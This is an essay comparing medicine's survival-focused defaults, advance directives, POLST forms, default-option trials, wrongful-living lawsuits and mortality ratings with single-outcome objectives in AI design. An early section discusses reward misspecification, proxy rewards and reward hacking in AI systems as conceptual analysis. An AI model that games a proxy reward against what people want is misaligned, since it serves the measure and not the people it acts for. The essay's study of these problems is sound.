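# Single-outcome objectives that override the stated preferences of the people they serve: medicine's experience and AI design

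## What a single-outcome objective is, and how patients state what they want

A single-outcome objective scores every action by its effect on one measured result, such as whether a patient is alive 90 days after treatment. Medicine relies heavily on such objectives. Most large studies of surgery still concentrate on complications and deaths, according to *Short-Term Functional Trajectories After Surgery in Older Adults*. *What matters most to older adults in treatment decision making* (Hanewinkel, van der Wal-Huisman and colleagues, 2025) notes that treatment guidelines often rest on trials whose main outcome is survival. Designers of AI systems use single-outcome objectives too, since a system that learns from rewards needs a number to learn from. But the measured result may not be what the principal, the person a doctor or an AI system acts for, most wants. Survival may be sensible to measure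 across thousands of patients, even if one of those patients cares more about another result of treatment.

Edith Marsh is an invented patient, and her odds are also invented. She is 82, lives alone and has a tumour that surgeons could remove. With surgery, she has a 50% chance of being alive in a year and a 15% chance of living independently at home. Without it, the chances are 35% and 30%. Surgery therefore raises her chance of survival by 15 percentage points and lowers her chance of living independently at home by the same amount.

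One simple way to compare the options is to score each as

w × P(alive) + (1 − w) × P(home)

where w is a preference weight, a number between 0 and 1 for how much being alive matters to her relative to living independently at home. Surgery then scores 0.15 + 0.35w and no surgery scores 0.30 + 0.05w. The two lines cross at w = 0.5.

| Weight on survival (w) | Surgery | No surgery | Better option |
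|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (survival only) | 0.50 | 0.35 | Surgery |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.34 | Surgery |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.31 | No surgery |

Everyone living at home is also alive, so the formula gives 1 point for being alive at home, the weight w for being alive but dependent on others, and 0 for death. If Marsh's w is below 0.5, a year that ends in a nursing home is worth less than half as much to her as a year that ends at home, and she does better without the operation. (The formula doesn't cover someone who thinks dependence is worse than death, who would need a negative weight.) A doctor or system that scores by survival alone has in effect set w to 1 for everybody, and will recommend surgery to every patient with these odds, whatever the patient says.

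### Mismeasurement and mismatch

In machine learning, a reward function is the rule that gives a learning system a number for each result. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a patient is alive at one year and 0 otherwise. For patients like Marsh, operating has an expected reward of 0.50 and not operating 0.35, so the best policy under this reward is to operate.

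Much of the writing on reward functions deals with a similar but distinct problem, mismeasurement, which a better measure would fix. Developers usually cannot write down the reward they have in mind, so they train on a proxy, a measured quantity that they design by hand or infer from human feedback, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the proxy misspecified whenever it ranks results differently from the true objective. Early in training, a high proxy score tends to go with real quality. As optimisation continues, the system reaches unfamiliar situations where a high score no longer reflects quality. This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a hospital register counted patients who died after a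 transfer elsewhere as survivors, staff could improve the figures by moving dying patients, without extending anyone's life.

In Marsh's case, the objective does not match what she wants. Suppose the register traces every patient without error and the operation does raise the chance of survival. A year later she is alive and correctly counted, but she is in a nursing home, and she had said beforehand that she would rather stay at home and accept the risk. More accurate counting would not help her. Pursuing the objective more effectively would make matters worse, because more patients like her would have the operation, and pushing hard on one outcome tends to worsen the outcomes that the objective omits.

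The standard definitions of misspecification do not cover this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* measures misspecification as the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward, but in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* the true reward stands for what developers want. If the developers want patients to survive, the gap in Marsh's case is zero. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) comes closer. It treats the difference between the objective a developer writes down and the goal the developer intended as a separate type of error, and argues that some such difference is inevitable. But it still measures that error against the developer's goal, not Marsh's.

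Correcting a faulty survival register would serve every patient, but no single recommendation would serve every patient with Marsh's odds, because the right answer for a person with w = 0.2 is the wrong one for a person with w = 0.9. Mismatch could still be called mismeasurement, if survival is treated as a proxy for the patient's welfare, but that label hides this practical difference. The "true reward" would have to differ from person to person, and somebody would have to find out what it is in each case.

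### The instruments medicine uses

Medicine has built tools to find out and record patients' stated preferences, meaning what they have said or written that they want, as distinct from what others infer from their behaviour. While Marsh can decide for herself, she needs no document. She can say no, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus in medical ethics that doctors must ultimately defer to a patient with the mental capacity to decide. But *Advance Care Planning* (Carr and Luth, 2017) gives estimates that 45% to 70% of older adults facing treatment decisions at the end of life cannot make those decisions themselves.

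An advance directive is a document in which a person says what treatment they want, or who should decide for them, if they lose the capacity to make decisions. The part about treatment is often called a living will, and the part that appoints a decision-maker is a durable power of attorney for health care. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Advance Directives* (2022), counts oral statements as advance directives too. A person can use a directive to refuse treatment, but also to insist that doctors never stop life-sustaining treatment.

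A surrogate decides for a patient who cannot, and has two standards to work by. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate makes the decision the patient would have made, drawing on any directive and, in the AMA's guidance, on the patient's views about life and attitudes to sickness, suffering and particular procedures. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is good for the patient, weighing pain, likely benefit, resulting impairments and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

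In the usual order of priority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the patient's directive comes first, substituted judgment applies if there is no directive, and best interests apply only if nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes and values. A generic view of what is good for people is therefore used only at the last step, and even there it covers more than survival. A survival objective is narrower than that last step and leaves out the earlier ones.

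In the United States, people who are seriously ill or frail can have a POLST, a signed form that records their wishes about life-sustaining treatment as medical orders. A health professional fills it in after talking with the patient. According to National POLST, which promotes the form, emergency crews can act on a POLST but not on an advance directive, though a patient cannot use a POLST to appoint a surrogate. The form can also order full treatment. In one of the organisation's examples, a man with early dementia wants every effort at resuscitation for now and can revise the form as his condition changes.

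In a hospital, an order called code status determines whether staff will attempt resuscitation if a patient's heart or breathing stops. They will if the patient is "full code", but not if the patient has a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. Hospitals may offer more options. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* lists four at Stanford's hospital: full code, partial code, DNR and comfort care. Full code is the default if nobody has chosen otherwise. The AMA likewise advises doctors to follow the long-standing rule of attempting resuscitation, where medically appropriate, if the record has no DNR order. A DNR order covers only resuscitation, so a patient who has one may still want antibiotics, dialysis or an operation.

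Code status is therefore a small part of goals of care, the broader category in which *Code Status Documentation Availability and Accuracy Among Emergency Patients with End-stage Disease* places it. Goals of care are what a patient wants treatment to achieve, and goal-concordant care is care that matches them. To study it, researchers have to sort treatment by its apparent purpose. *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes* uses the categories of life extension, maintaining or improving function, and comfort, plus one for care whose purpose the researchers could not determine. Marsh's wish to live at home is a goal that neither "full code" nor "DNR" expresses, and a surgeon who knew only her code status would know almost nothing about her weight w.

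### How far people differ

Many dialysis patients do not put survival first, so setting w to 1 is not a harmless shortcut. *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation* (Wong, Prince and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 933 people on long-term dialysis at 31 units around Seattle and Nashville. Participants imagined being very sick and unable to speak for themselves, then chose between care that extends life as much as possible, even with more pain and discomfort, and care that relieves pain and discomfort as much as possible, even if it shortens life. Of the participants, 48.4% chose comfort, 19.2% chose longevity, and 32.4% were unsure.

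The same patients' answers also show how hard it is to get from a general goal to a specific order. In the comfort group, 78% said they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and 52% a mechanical ventilator if they had to choose at the time of the survey. These choices may be consistent with their goal, because the question about goals concerned a grave illness in the future, the question about CPR concerned the present, and people may well care less about survival as their health declines. Some patients may also not have known what CPR involves or how seldom it helps; Wong and colleagues did not check.

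Later treatment also differed little by stated goal. Of the 377 participants who died during follow-up, an estimated 32% of the comfort group received hospice care, compared with 23% of everyone else, and 56% of the comfort group died in hospital, compared with 52%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the 239 with complete Medicare records for their last month, 23.5% of the comfort group and 26.1% of the rest had an intensive procedure such as CPR or ventilation. Wong and colleagues suspect that care defaults strongly to prolonging life, but they call these comparisons exploratory. The numbers are small, and participants died on average 1.7 years after the survey, so some may have changed their minds.

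Many people seem to want longer survival even if it means less comfort, so medicine is not always forcing survival on patients who would prefer comfort. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* (Kenny, Street and Hall, 2025) reports a discrete choice experiment, which infers what people value from a series of forced choices. The researchers showed 1,502 Australian adults the last months of three hypothetical cancer patients, one given palliative care and two given chemotherapy, and asked which course was best. Each respondent did this 15 times, with varying amounts of time alive, in hospital, and at home with more or less disability. After setting aside 432 people who seemed to answer at random, the researchers sorted the other 1,070 into four groups. The largest, 33.5%, favoured longer survival however the patient spent the time. Another 26.1% would give up some survival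 for less time in hospital or bedridden at home, 22.5% strongly favoured palliative care, and 17.9% strongly opposed it.

The groups that leaned towards survival or active treatment together made up 51.4%, and the groups that leaned the other way made up 48.6%. The answers from the 17.9% may be less reliable, because that group was more likely than the survival group to rush through the survey. The respondents were also judging other people's deaths rather than planning their own.

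The answers from respondents who were willing to trade come close to a measured preference weight. They valued eight extra months of being able to do only some usual activities about as much as four extra months of being able to do all of them, so a month of reduced capacity was worth roughly half a month of full capacity. This figure does not transfer directly to Marsh, because losing some activities is not the same as losing one's independence, but it matches the weight at which her decision would change.

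Two other studies compared her two outcomes, survival and independence, among older or chronically ill people, with opposite results. Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, asked patients in the English East Midlands to score four outcomes from 0 to 100. Among the 884 who gave a clear ranking, 44% put keeping alive first and 33% put maintaining independence first. In the Netherlands, Hanewinkel and colleagues gave 333 visitors to a fair for the over-50s a series of choices between treatments for a life-threatening illness. Independence mattered most overall, and only one class of respondents, about 22%, put life expectancy first. Compared with six months of life, two years had a clear positive effect on people's choices, while five years had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People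 are unlikely to value five years less than two, so the exact weights are less reliable than the broad ranking.

Part of the disagreement between surveys comes from how researchers ask. In the East Midlands study, 64% of the 2,454 respondents gave no usable ranking, because they scored two outcomes equally or left one blank. The median scores for keeping alive and maintaining independence were 98 and 97. Most people want both, and many resist choosing until they have to. In *Older people's goals of care in relation to frailty status*, 1,278 older people rated each goal separately, and 87% called avoiding a nursing home very important, while 31% said the same of extending life. When Kenny and colleagues asked respondents directly about their own care, they preferred comfort to longer life by 63.3% to 25.6%, a wider margin than their choices about hypothetical patients would suggest.

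Patients' stated preferences also depend on how severe the imagined condition is. In *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 69% of 5,373 older Americans said they would reject all life-prolonging treatment in scenarios of severe disability or severe pain. Yet in *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)*, a substantial proportion of patients chose life-extending treatment over supportive care even when no option offered a cure.

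Age is a weak guide to what a patient wants. In the East Midlands, people aged 65 or over had about 1.5 times the odds of putting independence first, compared with younger respondents. *Quality or quantity of life?* (Aleixo, Ani and Sedhom, 2025) found that older patients at one American cancer centre were somewhat more likely to put quality of life first, but the median age was 80 among those who did and 77 among those who did not. Marsh, at 82, could easily belong to either group.

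## The default of prolonging life, and how recorded wishes are missed

When a patient's heart stops, hospital staff have minutes to act and often no time to find out what the patient wanted. They now attempt resuscitation on almost everyone unless an order forbids it, but the technique was first used on a narrower group. In 1960 William Kouwenhoven, James Jude and Guy Knickerbocker of Johns Hopkins University reported that rhythmic pressure on the chest could keep blood circulating until the heart restarted. Many of their patients had collapsed during surgery or anaesthesia and had a fair chance of recovering. Hospitals soon used the technique far more widely, including on patients dying of long illnesses. Doctors who thought an attempt pointless sometimes staged a slow, half-hearted one, or told colleagues not to try without writing the instruction down.

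DNR policies brought those decisions into the open. Two Boston hospitals published theirs in 1976. That same year, the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed the father of Karen Ann Quinlan, a permanently unconscious young woman, to have her ventilator removed. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar case in 1990, in which Nancy Cruzan's parents wanted to end her tube feeding. The court assumed that competent people have a constitutional right to refuse life-saving treatment, but it let Missouri require clear and convincing evidence that a patient who could no longer make decisions would have refused.

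After Cruzan, written evidence of a patient's wishes mattered much more. Later that year, Congress passed the Patient Self-Determination Act. The Act requires every institution certified by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to give patients written information about their right to make an advance directive (Socha, 2010, *End-of-Life Decision Making and the Role of Advance Directives*). Institutions must also ask patients whether they have one and note the answer in the patient's record.

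Patients gained ways to opt out of life-prolonging care, but it remained the default. Most US hospitals still give it unless there is a document to the contrary, according to Prigerson, Viola and colleagues (2023), in *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*.

### The case for the default

There is a good argument for resuscitating people whose wishes are unknown. Let p be the probability that a patient wants resuscitation, c_u the cost of an unwanted resuscitation and c_d the cost of a wrongly permitted death. If staff go ahead, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_u. If they hold back, it is p × c_d. Going ahead is the better bet when the second figure is larger than the first, which rearranges to

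p > c_u / (c_u + c_d)

If a wrongly permitted death is nine times as bad as an unwanted resuscitation, staff should attempt resuscitation whenever the chance that the patient would want it is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. They should therefore attempt it even if they think it 85% likely that the patient would refuse, because that leaves a 15% chance that the patient would want it.

Setting c_d high is reasonable because a patient who wakes on a ventilator she never wanted can have it withdrawn, while nobody can undo a death. For most groups of patients, p is also well above 0.1. Even most of the comfort-minded dialysis patients in Wong and colleagues' survey wanted CPR for the time being.

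The rule assumes that resuscitation works. If it succeeds with probability s, the expected harm of withholding it from a willing patient is only s × c_d, because she might have died anyway, and the threshold becomes c_u / (c_u + s × c_d). *The Wrongful Resuscitation* (Teno, 2008), a commentary on a hospital error, cites an older study in which resuscitation succeeded for fewer than 1 in 100 nursing home residents aged 70 or over. With s at 0.01 and the same nine-to-one ratio, the threshold rises to about 0.92. That calculation treats the harm of an unwanted attempt as mainly broken ribs and a violent death, which don't depend on the attempt working. On that view, it is hard to justify the same default for a healthy 40-year-old and a very frail 90-year-old. If the harm is mainly survival in a state the patient wanted to avoid, it also depends on success, and the threshold stays at 0.1.

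Once staff know that a patient has refused, they no longer need to guess from what other people want. p is then only the chance that she has changed her mind, that the form is wrong, or that she meant it for a different situation. If that chance is 2%, a threshold of 0.1 favours leaving her alone. Raising c_d to 99 times c_u would preserve the default, because the threshold would fall to 0.01 and a 2% doubt would be enough to justify overriding her. But hardly any document could meet that standard. c_d would also no longer measure harm to the patient, since her refusal already shows how she compares the two outcomes. A competent patient's refusal also has ethical and legal authority that does not depend on the odds.

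The default is therefore only as good as the means of opting out of it. The argument also depends on the assumption that patients have a preference for staff to discover.

### Defaults on the form itself

Two randomised experiments tested the second assumption. The first, reported in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals For End-Of-Life Care* (Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), involved 132 outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania. All were at least 50, had an incurable chest disease such as lung cancer, and had no advance directive. Each received one of three legally valid directives. One had comfort-oriented care and refusal of life support already marked, one had life extension and acceptance of life support already marked, and one had nothing marked. Patients could cross out a marked option and choose another.

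A larger trial by Halpern's group, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days and care choices* (2020), used the same three-way design with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania. The figures below cover only patients who returned completed forms, 94 in the first trial and 264 in the second.

| Patient's choice | Comfort pre-marked | Nothing pre-marked | Life extension pre-marked |
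|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort as overall goal, 2013 trial | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| Comfort as overall goal, 2020 trial | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| Refuse CPR, 2013 trial | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| Refuse a feeding tube, 2013 trial | 54% | 45% | 26% |

Many patients never returned a form. When the researchers counted them as not choosing comfort, the gap between the two pre-marked forms narrowed but remained. The shares choosing comfort became 50% and 31% in the 2013 trial, and 33.9% and 22.0% in the 2020 trial.

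After the first trial, an investigator telephoned the patients, explained the trick, read their choices back and offered to let them change them. Two of 95 wanted to reconsider, but neither changed a decision about treatment. Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life, which would not be surprising, since people rarely make such choices and get no chance to learn from the results.

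That is true of some patients, but probably a minority. If marking an option never drives anyone away from it, then in the 2013 trial about 43% would have chosen comfort on either pre-marked form, 23% would have chosen it on neither, and the remaining 34% would have chosen whichever option was pre-marked. In the 2020 trial the last group was 26%. So roughly a quarter to a third of patients were open to steering, and the rest would have made the same choice on either form. The pattern also appears outside the United States, though the starting point differs. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* studied Chinese patients with advanced cancer and found that 66% kept life extension when the form had it pre-marked, compared with 37.2% who chose it on a matching form without a default.

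These results make a ticked box weaker evidence of what someone wants, particularly if the box came pre-ticked. They don't support prolonging life by default either, because a patient whose choice depends on the form has given no more reason to prolong life than to withhold treatment. When no box was pre-ticked, at least half of the American patients chose comfort, although the 2013 form listed comfort first, which may have raised that share.

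The 2020 trial also followed patients for a median of 18 months and found no evidence that the different forms led to different care. Patients given the comfort form spent a median of 554 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 550 for the life-extension form and 486 for the unmarked one, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Place of death, admissions to intensive care and the cost of inpatient care did not differ either. Nearly half the patients had returned no valid form, which would dilute any effect. What people write in a directive may also often have little effect on what happens to them.

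### From a wish to a treatment

A patient's refusal of treatment takes effect only if someone elicits it, records it, finds it when it matters, interprets it and acts on it. Much of the evidence on where this process fails comes from SUPPORT, the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, which covered about 10,000 seriously ill patients at five American teaching hospitals between 1989 and 1994.

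Many patients' wishes are never discussed. *Patient Preferences for Communication with Physicians About End-of-Life Decisions* reports that seriously ill patients in hospital seldom discussed CPR with their doctors, and that most who had not done so did not want to. This suggests that doctors are not solely to blame. Some patients did want the conversation but never had it, and Black patients and younger patients were more likely to be in this group.

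Writing a directive did not guarantee that a doctor knew about it. *Advance directives have little impact on EOL care*, published by Relias Media, reports that among SUPPORT patients who had a directive, only one in ten had discussed it with a doctor when writing it, and about a third had their wishes documented in the medical record. Doctors also failed to turn known or knowable wishes into orders. Teno notes that nearly half of the patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation, according to interviews with them or their relatives, had no DNR order.

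Zingmond, Powell and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents*, linked the records of 1.1 million California nursing home residents to their hospital use from 2011 to 2016. Residents spent 28% of their time in the homes without a POLST and another 11% with one that lacked a signature. After adjustment for health and other characteristics, residents without a POLST used hospitals almost exactly as much as residents whose POLST ordered CPR and full treatment. In practice, having no POLST amounted to a request for full treatment. Some of these residents may have wanted that, but those with cognitive impairment were less likely to have a POLST and are also the least able to correct a wrong guess.

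Hospital staff may not see a patient's directive even when one exists. Teno cites a 1995 study of nursing home residents who had a directive and were admitted to hospital. Staff recognised the directive in only 26% of cases, but when they did, it influenced treatment 86% of the time. Together, these figures imply that about 22% of the directives affected care and that most of the rest went unrecognised. Electronic records have not fully solved this. Some leave out POLST forms, and relatives do not always mention them, according to UW Newsroom's *Signed orders help patients avoid unwanted ICU care*.

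The case that prompted Teno's commentary shows how several failures can occur together. An 80-year-old man who had already survived one resuscitation signed a DNR form because he did not want another. He later arrived at an emergency department in extreme pain with a ruptured aorta. He had the form with him, but neither the emergency staff nor the surgeon looked at it, and the surgeon operated. Afterwards the man was angry that they had operated. An internist wrote a DNR order, but the surgeon was furious and changed it back to full code, giving way only when the hospital's ethicist intervened. The form did not strictly rule out an operation, but a surgeon who had read it would have had good reason to ask whether he wanted one.

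Even staff who have read a directive must decide whether it applies yet. *Role of Written Advance Directives in Decision Making* (Teno et al., 1998) reconstructed 14 SUPPORT cases in which a very ill patient reportedly had a directive and had become less able to make decisions. The directive played an important part in five cases and a limited role in seven, and the other two patients turned out not to have one. Families and doctors often did not regard the patient as "absolutely, hopelessly ill", so the directive never seemed to apply. In other cases, the directive was vague, or the surrogate was absent or overwhelmed. In the five cases where the directive mattered, doctors stopped life-sustaining treatment only when the patient was past hope. A condition such as "if I am terminally ill" depends on a judgment about prognosis, and a team trying to save someone will usually be optimistic.

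Finally, patients may receive treatment that conflicts with a known goal. *Assessment of Discordance Between Surrogate Care Goals and Medical Treatment* (Comer, Hickman and colleagues, 2020) studied 363 patients aged 65 or over who could not make their own decisions, in three hospitals in the American Midwest. The researchers asked each patient's surrogate whether the best goal was comfort, life-sustaining treatment, or an intermediate course that might include some hospital care but not the most burdensome kinds. Medical records showed that 169 patients (46.6%) had at least one treatment or code status order at odds with the surrogate's goal.

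Most of that total came from patients who were still full code, the hospitals' default. At the first interview, 41 patients with a comfort goal and 93 with an intermediate goal were full code. Ten patients in these two groups received CPR. Full code does not clearly conflict with an intermediate goal, because a person can dislike burdensome treatment and still want CPR. Using a narrower definition, which for comfort patients counted only intensive care, ventilation, surgery and CPR, Comer and colleagues found that 62 patients (17%) had discordant care. This is a better estimate of how often patients got a major treatment that did not fit the goal, but it still relies on the surrogate's goal, which may not have been the patient's. After adjustment, patients with a living will were not clearly less likely to have discordant care.

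A POLST records a patient's treatment wishes as medical orders, which should make them more likely to be followed. *Association of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment with ICU Admission* (Lee, Brumback and colleagues, 2020) examined 1,818 chronically ill patients who had a POLST, died between 2010 and 2017, and were hospitalized in their last six months. During their last hospital stay, 31% of patients with comfort-only orders went to intensive care, as did 46% of those with limited-treatment orders and 62% of those with full-treatment orders. Across the comfort-only and limited-treatment groups, 38% received intensive care that may have conflicted with their orders. Among comfort-only patients, the figure was 45% for those admitted after trauma and 27% for the rest. Perhaps staff thought the orders applied to slow decline and not to a fall or car crash, or had no time to read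 them.

The 38% figure leaves out people whose POLST kept them out of hospital altogether, who are the form's clearest successes. Lee also told UW Newsroom that intensive care against a POLST is not always inappropriate, because circumstances change and people change their minds. Only 14% of the comfort-only patients had ventilation, CPR, dialysis or drugs to support blood pressure, less than half the share who entered intensive care.

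The care patients receive also depends on where they are treated. Hart, Harhay and colleagues (2015), in *Variability Among US Intensive Care Units*, examined patients who arrived in intensive care with existing limits on treatment. Halpern, the study's senior author, said in *ICUs Vary on Managing Pre-Existing Care Limits* that differences among the patients could not account for how much practice varied between units. More patients had their treatment increased than reduced.

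Helping patients, families and doctors discuss and record wishes has done surprisingly little to make care follow them. SUPPORT included a trial in which specially trained nurses gave doctors and families detailed prognoses and helped them talk. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995) concludes that more opportunity for communication may not be enough to change established practice. In a smaller Swiss trial with 115 patients, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, staff documented wishes about resuscitation for 89% of the patients who had the planning consultation and 64% of the others. Doctors or surrogates knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases, up from 30%. But except for wishes about where to spend their last days, patients' wishes were not fulfilled more often. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a modest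 benefit.

### When staff know what the patient wants

Doctors do not appear to override patients routinely. In the 14 SUPPORT narratives, no doctor unilaterally disregarded a patient's preference. Teno adds that the many missing DNR orders in SUPPORT did not lead to a resuscitation against a patient's wishes, and she calls such resuscitations exceedingly rare.

Large studies of the POLST also suggest that staff tend to follow recorded wishes. In the Californian nursing homes, treatment varied with the level of care ordered. Compared with residents who had no POLST, those with orders for no CPR and comfort care spent 56 fewer days in hospital and 22 fewer days in intensive care per 100 person-years. Zingmond and colleagues note that earlier research also found that staff generally follow preferences they know about. *Ceiling of Care in Acute Care Settings*, a review, cites a study of 26,128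 emergency patients in which those with treatment limits on a POLST had about 0.3 times the odds of going to intensive care. People who choose comfort care may differ from others in ways that such studies cannot measure, so the forms may not explain the whole difference, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with general indifference to patients' wishes.

The evidence for deliberate overriding is thinner. *Wrongful Living*, a law review article by Lopez and Vars (2019), cites a survey in which doctors' answers to hypothetical cases went against the patient's directive 65% of the time, often because of the expected outcome or the family's wishes. Doctors may act differently at the bedside. Lopez and Vars also describe a real case, that of Beatrice Weisman, a stroke patient whose husband had signed an order against resuscitation. Staff at her Maryland hospital revived her in 2013 although the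 form lay on top of her chart. They broke her ribs and her lungs collapsed, and she went home needing care around the clock.

Not all the errors prolong life. Prigerson and colleagues followed 278 patients with advanced cancer, asked them a median of 111 days before death whether they put longer life or comfort first, and compared the answers with their care in the last week of life. Among those who had done some advance planning, 84% of the comfort group and 30% of the longer-life group received matching care. Planning made no clear difference to the longer-life group. Patients in that group counted as a match only if they had ventilation, CPR, tube feeding, chemotherapy or intensive care in the final week, so the other 70% were not necessarily denied treatment. Some could have stopped by then after months of it. Yet if American medicine always prolonged life by default, far more of these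 patients would have had such treatment in their last week. In Comer and colleagues' study, too, 7 of the 56 patients whose surrogates wanted life-sustaining treatment had a DNR order.

The studies suggest that more harm comes from staff not knowing about a patient's refusal, or doubting that it applies, than from staff defying it. Staff mostly respect refusals that they have seen and think apply. But when a form is missing or unsigned, or its conditions are ambiguous, the patient gets the default of life-prolonging treatment. Earlier errors therefore tend to lead to more treatment, whatever the staff at the bedside intend.

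### Unwanted life in court

The law long gave hospitals little reason to fix this. Patients and their families have sued over "wrongful prolongation of life", or wrongful living, and Lopez and Vars explain why courts rejected these claims. Some judges said that only a legislature could create such a claim. Others held that being alive is not an injury, or that no court could calculate damages for the difference between an impaired life and no life. Wrongful death suits are familiar and can be expensive, and one hospital administrator said that a hospital would prefer to face a wrongful living claim.

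In the threshold rule, liability replaces the patient's losses with the hospital's. If the hospital loses nothing from an unwanted resuscitation, c_u and the threshold are both 0, and the hospital does best to resuscitate whenever there is any chance that the patient wants it. Lopez and Vars think that publishing hospitals' death rates also encourages resuscitation.

New York has moved furthest from this position in recent years, through the case of Gerald Greenberg. In a living will signed in 2011, Greenberg refused resuscitation, ventilation, tube feeding and antibiotics if he had irreversible brain damage and could never again make decisions. By 2016 he was 63, had advanced Alzheimer's disease and could not recognise his wife. He entered a hospital in New Rochelle with sepsis. His son signed a MOLST, New York's version of the POLST, asking for comfort measures only, and the first doctor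 wrote "no antibiotics" in the chart and confirmed it with his wife. According to the complaint, a second doctor noted these instructions and ordered intravenous antibiotics anyway. Greenberg lived about 30 more days, in pain. He and his family had stated, recorded, delivered and confirmed the refusal, so none of the earlier stages had failed.

The trial judge dismissed the suit, following a 2009 New York decision that being alive is not an injury. In *Greenberg v. Montefiore New Rochelle Hospital* (2022), an appeals court reinstated it. The court reasoned that the family was seeking damages for pain and suffering caused by treatment without consent, which is ordinary malpractice, and that courts routinely award damages for pain. No one had to decide the philosophical question of whether Greenberg was better off dead, because he had specified in advance when he refused treatment.

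The court took the family's allegations as true, as it must at that stage, and decided only that the case could go ahead. The campaign group Compassion & Choices, which had filed a brief supporting the family, overstated the ruling in *For First Time, New York Court Rules Individuals are Entitled to Damages* (2022). Later that year the court let a case brought by the estate of Pasquale Lanzetta go ahead on the same basis, according to the New York Courts site. A trial judge in *Lanzetta v Montefiore Med. Ctr* (2021) had ruled that New York law recognised no claim for the roughly 20 days by which unwanted treatment had allegedly prolonged his life.

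In November 2025 a second New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, accepted the claim in *Cianci v University of Rochester*, but the family still lost. Emergency staff had given Donald Tuohey chest compressions without knowing that he had a MOLST refusing them. They revived him, allegedly breaking ribs, and he died of another heart attack hours later. The court held that an emergency does not in itself excuse staff from following a MOLST, though it may affect what counts as reasonable care. It threw out the jury's award because the family's expert had described what hospitals could or should do to make such forms known, but not what the accepted standard of care required. Under this ruling, a hospital may be liable for not knowing about a patient's MOLST if the family proves that competent hospitals would have known.

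Results elsewhere are mixed. A Georgia hospital appealed to the state supreme court but failed to get a similar suit dismissed, and it settled for $1 million, according to Relias Media's *Lawsuits Allege Patients' End-of-Life Wishes Ignored*. The patient's directive had never reached her chart, although the chart did contain a note not to intubate her without first calling her agent. In another case, an Indiana appeals court sided with the providers because the living will refused resuscitation only if the patient had an incurable condition and would die soon, according to Quarles' *Appellate Court Dismissal on Suit regarding Life-Prolonging Care*. The estate of Sarah Marie Cooper filed suit in West Virginia in February 2026, according to Compassion & Choices' *Lawsuit seeks damages from hospital that did not abide by advance healthcare directive* (2026).

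Courts have also heard cases about patients who asked for more treatment, not less. UNLV's *Chapter 5.C* describes Elizabeth Alexander, a Californian with terminal pancreatic cancer whose directive and POLST both requested every measure to prolong her life. Her doctors judged resuscitation futile and wrote a DNR order, and when her heart stopped, staff did not try to restart it. An appeals court rejected liability because state law lets providers decline medically ineffective care.

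J.L.S., an 86-year-old man, had switched from DNR to full code while he still had the capacity to decide, according to the record quoted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re J.L.S* (2026). As his condition worsened, his guardian asked the court for authority to withdraw the ventilator and rule out reintubation. The court refused in March 2026. Medical Futility Blog's *Delaware Court Refuses to Override Patient Advance Directive* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that a worse prognosis alone does not allow a guardian or a court to disregard a patient's valid instructions.

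## What happens when hospitals are scored on survival

American hospitals have another reason to prolong life, because regulators, insurers and the public judge them partly on how many of their patients die. A raw count of deaths would be unfair to hospitals that take the sickest patients. Analysts therefore often use the standardised mortality ratio:

observed deaths / expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is the sum of every patient's probability of dying, which a statistical model estimates from facts such as age, diagnosis and blood pressure. If the ratio of actual to expected deaths is above 1, more patients died than expected, which people usually take as a sign of poor care.

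Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients, each with a predicted 20% risk of death, so 20 deaths are expected. Ten of the patients refuse ventilation. Of the other 90, 18 die, as predicted. If staff honour the ten refusals, 7 of those patients die, which makes 25 deaths and a ratio of actual to expected deaths of 1.25. If staff override the refusals, 3 of the ten die, which makes 21 deaths and a ratio of 1.05. The hospital appears to give worse care when it respects its patients' wishes, although its results are the same for everyone who accepted treatment. This happens because the model doesn't account for the refusals, so it predicts only 2 deaths among the ten patients.

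### The effect on real ratings

Medicare publishes each hospital's rate of deaths within 30 days of admission for several conditions. It adjusts these rates for some 20 to 40 kinds of illness, but not for whether a patient arrived with a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. *Association of Do-Not-Resuscitate Patient Case Mix With Publicly Reported Risk-Standardized Hospital Mortality* (Pollock, Herrin and colleagues, 2020) covers 4.9 million Medicare admissions for heart attack, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia and chronic lung disease between mid-2015 and mid-2018. About 16% of the patients had a DNR order on arrival. Among heart failure patients, the share was below 6% in the lowest fifth of hospitals and above 25% in the highest fifth.

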